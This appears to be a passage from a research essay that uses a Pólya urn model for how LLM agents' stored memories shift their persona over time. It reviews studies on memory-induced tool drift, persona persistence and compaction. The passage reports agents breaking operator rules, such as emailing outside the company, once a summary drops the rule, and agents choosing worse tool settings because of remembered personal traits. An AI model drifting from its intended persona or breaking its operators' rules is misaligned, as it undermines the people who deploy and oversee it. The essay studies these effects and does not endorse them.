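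Let *x* be the share of other-persona records among *N* records. With probability *x*, their number grows from *xN* to *xN* + 1, and otherwise it stays the same. The expected new share is therefore

(*xN* + *x*) / (*N* + 1) = *x*.

The share is a martingale, like the weight on a persona in the Bayesian account. That weight ended up at 0 or 1 in each rollout, but the share can settle anywhere in between, because each new record changes the share less than the one before. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the standard result that every urn settles at a random share, and that all shares are equally likely if the urn starts with one ball of each colour. One agent in ten would then spend more than 90% of its sessions in the other persona, and one in ten less than 10%, although all began with the same memory.

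The table shows how quickly chance loses its influence on an agent whose records are evenly split:

| Sessions so far | Change in share from one more record | Where the share will settle (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 points | 2.5% to 97.5% |
| 10 | 4 points | 23% to 77% |
| 100 | 0.5 points | 40% to 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 points | 47% to 53% |

Economists call this random limit "lock-in", as Pemantle notes, but it is weaker than the lock-in described so far. The agent's share locks in, at 30% for example, but the agent keeps switching between personas forever.

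A developer can reduce the effect of chance by supplying records in advance. With nine Assistant records and one other, the final share of non-Assistant records averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. With 90 Assistant records and 10 others, the standard deviation is 3 points.

The shuffling check described earlier also fails on the urn, because the probability of a sequence of sessions depends only on how many were in each persona, not on their order. For example, "other, other, Assistant" has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and "Assistant, other, other" has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. Although every session influences all later ones, the sessions look exactly like those of agents that never learn from their records but had different fixed tendencies from the start. To detect this kind of feedback, researchers have to edit the records or run the same agent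 several times.

### Where real memory systems differ from the urn

An agent doesn't always copy the record it retrieves. Suppose, as with Model 1 in the first example, that it has a 2% chance of leaving the Assistant persona after retrieving an Assistant record, and an 18% chance of returning to it after retrieving an other-persona record. Pemantle shows that an urn in which every colour can lead to every other settles at one fixed share of each colour. Here the share of other-persona records settles at 0.02/(0.02 + 0.18) = 10%, as in the two-state chain.

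The chain approaches 10% much faster than the urn. Each turn multiplies the chain's expected distance from 10% by 0.8. Each session multiplies the urn's expected distance by 1 − 0.2/(*N* + 1), which gets closer to 1 as records accumulate. Starting from an even split, the chain's average share comes within one percentage point of 10% after 17 turns, whereas the urn's takes about 250 million sessions. After 200 sessions, the urn's average share is still about 26%.

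Alves and Rosales (2025), in *Friedman vs. Pólya*, prove a related result for an urn where each draw usually adds a ball of the drawn colour but occasionally adds balls of both colours. Each colour's share converges to one half, however rare the exception. They simulated a 5% chance of the exception with 2,000 draws and with 20 million, and describe the convergence as very slow. By the same kind of calculation as above, increasing the draws 10,000-fold reduces the typical distance from one half by a little under 60%. A study of a few hundred sessions could therefore find lasting, apparently random differences between agents even if all of them would eventually reach the same mixture.

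*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) measured how an agent's errors depend on the records it retrieves. The error rate was 32% when the retrieved records were correct and rose with a slope of about 0.38 as the share of wrong ones increased. The slope would be 1 if the agent copied its records exactly, as in the urn without exceptions. If this agent stored every result, the share of wrong records would settle fairly quickly at about 52%, where *x* = 0.32 + 0.38*x*. The effect grew with the number of records retrieved, and going from all correct to all wrong records added 15 percentage points of error with one record and 33 with eight. The paper measured mistakes, and a persona might be easier or harder to copy.

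Real agents also search for relevant records instead of drawing at random. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. Memory then works more like a separate urn for each kind of task. An agent might settle into being outside the Assistant persona 5% of the time in coding and 60% of the time in late-night conversations. Each new subject would also start with few records, which is when chance matters most.

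Deleting records changes the result again. Suppose the memory holds 100 records and each new record replaces an old one at random. If the agent always copies what it retrieves, one persona eventually fills the memory permanently, which is lock-in in the full sense. Starting from an even split, this takes about 6,900 sessions on average. If the agent occasionally doesn't copy what it retrieves, the memory has a single long-run mixture of personas regardless of its starting contents, because it has finitely many states and can move between all of them.

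### Shifts caused by stored content

A memory can change an agent's behaviour without any feedback. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether remembered facts about a user's private life affect unrelated professional work. In one example, the memory records that the user skims novels. When the agent then has to merge a large product catalogue, it should choose the comprehensive validation setting but may choose the quick one.

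The benchmark has 105 such scenarios, covering five personal traits and seven professions. The researchers ran eight models with no memories, neutral memories, and memories that expressed the trait, five times each. They measured the share of important settings that changed from the value chosen without memories to a worse one. This share was 0.38 to 0.83 with the trait memories, depending on the model, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories.

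These rates describe worst cases, because a language model rewrote each scenario over up to four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, and the researchers kept the most effective version. Some memories also shared words, such as "quick", with the tool's settings. To remove this overlap, Dabas and colleagues moved the memories to different scenarios. The excess over neutral memories then fell from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4, so the shared words explained 15% of the effect in Gemini and more than half in GPT-5.4.

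The drift persisted with three widely used memory systems that choose what to store automatically. These systems often dropped the personal context, so a remark about novels was stored as a general preference for speed. In Llama-3.3-70B, the memories also shifted internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to show the trait. Such memories seem to work like an unintended line in the system prompt.

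Even a small fraction of trait memories could produce nearly the maximum drift. This also conflicts with the urn, in which a record's influence is proportional to its share. If personas behave the same way, a few records from one bad session could have a disproportionately large effect.

*DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the model's reasoning instead of its actions. The researchers chose 422 open questions, such as how to handle a workplace dispute, whose answers three annotators agreed should not depend on who was asking. Four models answered with and without a stored fact about the user, for instance their age, occupation or disability. Another model labelled each reasoning step with one of 11 kinds of value, such as preventing harm or emotional experience. The researchers then measured how much the sequence of labels with the fact differed from the sequence without it.

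All ten kinds of fact changed the reasoning of all four models. On one of the two measures, the average change was 0.75 to 0.98 standard deviations for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 to 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 0.35 to 0.49 for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1. If scores follow a bell curve, a change of 0.8 puts the average response beyond about 79% of those without the fact. Meaningless additions such as extra punctuation had no significant effect in the two models that Fang and colleagues used to validate the measure. In all four models, the facts changed the reasoning significantly more than such additions did. Disability and being transgender were among the facts with the largest effects. The final answers often remained plausible, but human raters found them less helpful.

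Both experiments measured single responses, so they show that stored facts can change the chance of a behaviour, but not whether the change grows, fades or stays constant. If the memory stays the same and nothing else accumulates, the switching chances should be constant, and the usual formula applies with new values of *a* and *b*.

### Whether an agent's own records feed back

Feedback requires an agent's behaviour to change its records and those records to change its later behaviour. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether a persona can survive in memory after its description is removed. An agent running on GPT-4.1-mini started with a self-description that told it to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that told it to be concise and decisive, let the agent store memories, and then restored the original description. A judge rated the agent's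 decisive manner on a scale from 1 to 7, giving it 2.0 before the change, 7.0 with the new description and memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. The agent kept (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 68% of the shift.

But the memories came from conversations in which the user asked for speed and few caveats. An agent that kept the original description throughout might have stored the same requests and become just as decisive. The experiment didn't include such an agent, so the remaining shift may reflect the user's stated preferences rather than a persona that lasted longer than its description. The experiment also used only five tasks and one model.

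In a second experiment, Tallam tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and replaced the judge with two measures of how different the texts were. The corresponding figures were 78% and 80% on a measure of meaning, and over 90% on a count of changed characters. These figures are poor evidence of persistence because the memory was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers that neither model had written. As Tallam describes the design, nothing in the restored context came from the decisive persona, so the remaining difference must come from adding unrelated text and from ordinary variation between responses.

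The experiment has several limitations, many of which Tallam acknowledges. It compared the control response only with itself, so the control's distance was zero by construction and the experiment had no estimate of ordinary variation to subtract. Response length also affected the count of changed characters. Haiku's responses after restoration were further in meaning from the originals (0.145) than its responses under the decisive description without memories (0.130). Tallam plans a larger experiment to separate the effects of memory from those of other context changes.

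Exchanging memories between agents gives clearer evidence. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a small simulated social network in which 50 agents with fixed persona prompts posted, sent messages and wrote their own memories. Copies of some agents then received another agent's memories or persona prompt. Across 20 pairs, either exchange moved the recipient's measured behaviour about 60% of the way to the donor's, and memories moved it slightly further than prompts. Memories written by an agent can therefore shape a persona about as strongly as a persona prompt.

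An error can also return after someone deletes it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent can act badly because of a faulty rule, then infer the same rule again from the record of those actions. They let agents update their memories over ten rounds and compared agents that stored only records of past tasks with agents that also stored rules inferred from those records. Adding the rules lowered success on new tasks in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. With Llama 4 Scout on simulated science tasks, success fell from 20.0% to 7.2%. Agents that inferred fresh guidance for each task and then discarded it did better, at 30.6%. New rules also resembled earlier ones in ways that fit this explanation. The study measured ability rather than persona, but an agent could store a false belief about itself in the same way, and records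 of actions based on that belief would remain after the note was deleted.

### Forty days of a simulated life

*AutoPersonas* (Li, 2026) followed a persona for longer. Eight models each generated 40 days in the life of one fictional character, with five events per day, using summaries of earlier days to generate later ones. Li reports that the lives narrowed to a few familiar routines. Over successive five-day windows, 95.2% to 97.6% of events belonged to a category of action that had occurred before the window. That share passed 80% by day 9 and 90% by day 11 for every model.

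This measure would give nearly the same results for a character who never narrows. The events fell into only 10 or 11 categories, and once each has occurred, every later event counts as repetition. A character with no memory who picked one of ten categories at random for each event would average 95.9% and pass 80% on day 9 and 90% on day 10. Li also tried a stricter version, which counted an event as repetition only if its category had occurred at least three times before. The models then averaged 80.0% to 86.6%, and random choice would give about 85%.

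There is better evidence that the lives were repetitive, but not that they became more repetitive over time. The three most common categories made up 57% of events on average, compared with less than 40% if categories were chosen at random. Li also grouped the events into finer themes and counted an event as a repeat if its theme had already appeared. By that count, 79% to 88% of events were repeats. Showing that the lives narrowed would require comparing the spread of themes in early and late periods of equal length, because new themes become rarer over time even when events are drawn from a fixed list of themes.

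Li's company has a remedy but keeps secret how it works. In the company's full system, the remedy reduced the share of repeated themes from 61.8% to 39.4% and raised the number of themes from 55 to 103. Each version was run only once, so part of the difference could be chance. The run without the remedy also showed little sign of getting stuck, with 17, 9, 15 and 14 new themes in successive ten-day periods.

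Li ran the model Doubao a second time at a higher temperature. The number of categories stayed at 11, but events about caring for the character's family fell from 63 to 42 out of 200, and events in another recurring line of work rose from 27 to 45. The two runs started the same way and settled on noticeably different shares, as the urn model predicts, but the temperature change might equally be responsible. A few more runs at the original temperature would show which explanation is right.

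### Instructions lost in compaction

An agent can also change because its context has lost information. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule during a conversation, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. With the whole conversation in context, none of the seven models broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of cases, ranging from 0% to 59% across models.

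Compaction leads to violations when the summary omits the rule. In a broader set of 405 compacted contexts, agents never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but broke it 38% of the time when the summary left it out. In a test with GLM-5.1, a long conversation without compaction caused no violations. A summary without the rule produced a 60% violation rate, which fell to zero when the rule was added back to the same summary. The model that wrote the summary also mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM broke the rule in 53% of cases when working from DeepSeek's summary, while DeepSeek broke it in 13% when working from GLM's.

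This differs from goal drift in the usual sense because the agent no longer has the rule it breaks. Agents that never received the rule broke it 47% of the time, so losing it mostly returned the other agents to ordinary helpfulness. Compaction had little effect on rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's personal data, and no effect on rules in the system message, which the software kept word for word. That may be why Ding and colleagues found little change in agents' manner after compaction. An agent's manner comes from training and the general kind of text in the context, while a company's email rule may exist in a single sentence.

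Chen found that 88% of summaries kept the rule when allowed 300 words, but only 23% did when limited to 15. A summary can't restore a rule that the previous one dropped, so the loss is permanent. If each compaction had an 88% chance of keeping the rule, it would survive ten compactions 28% of the time and would eventually disappear from every rollout. Reinserting the rule after each compaction prevents this. It took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero.

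### Which studies last long enough

The experiments differ greatly in how often an agent's own output could affect its later behaviour:

| Study | What it followed | Rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Dabas and colleagues | Single tool calls | None |
| Fang and colleagues | Single answers | None |
| Chen | One request after a compaction | None |
| Tallam | Answers before and after a change of description | One period of storing memories, in the first experiment only |
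| Wang and colleagues | Success on tasks | Ten rounds of many tasks each |
| Li | Events in a character's life | 40 days |
| Alisch and colleagues | Messages, expressed traits and contacts | 65 hours |

Only two studies, one by Li and one by Alisch and colleagues, followed personas through many rounds of feedback, and neither estimates the long-run shares of different personas. Li's main comparison has one run per model, so it can't show whether a share is random.

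Alisch and colleagues ran the same world ten times from identical starting conditions and found that 32 of 37 population-wide measures were stable across runs. This does not rule out the urn model, because averaging over 50 agents hides most of the luck in each agent's outcome. If every agent settled independently at a random share between 0 and 100%, the population's average would still vary by only about 4 percentage points from run to run. Some pairs of agents became regular contacts in several runs, more often than chance would explain, which suggests that the starting personas, as well as early luck, influence the outcome. However, this result passed the stricter of two tests only in the main set-up, not with other models or sets of personas.

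The ten runs could provide a direct test. Each agent has ten copies with the same prompt and initial memory, so lasting differences between the copies can't come from differences at the start. Researchers could label each agent's persona in every hour and compare each persona's share of hours across the copies. If each hour were independent with a fixed 50% chance of the other persona, the shares after 65 hours would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. In the simple urn, the standard deviation would be about 29 points. The copies also met different agents, which would spread their shares somewhat even without memory. Running each agent alone with prepared messages would remove that influence.
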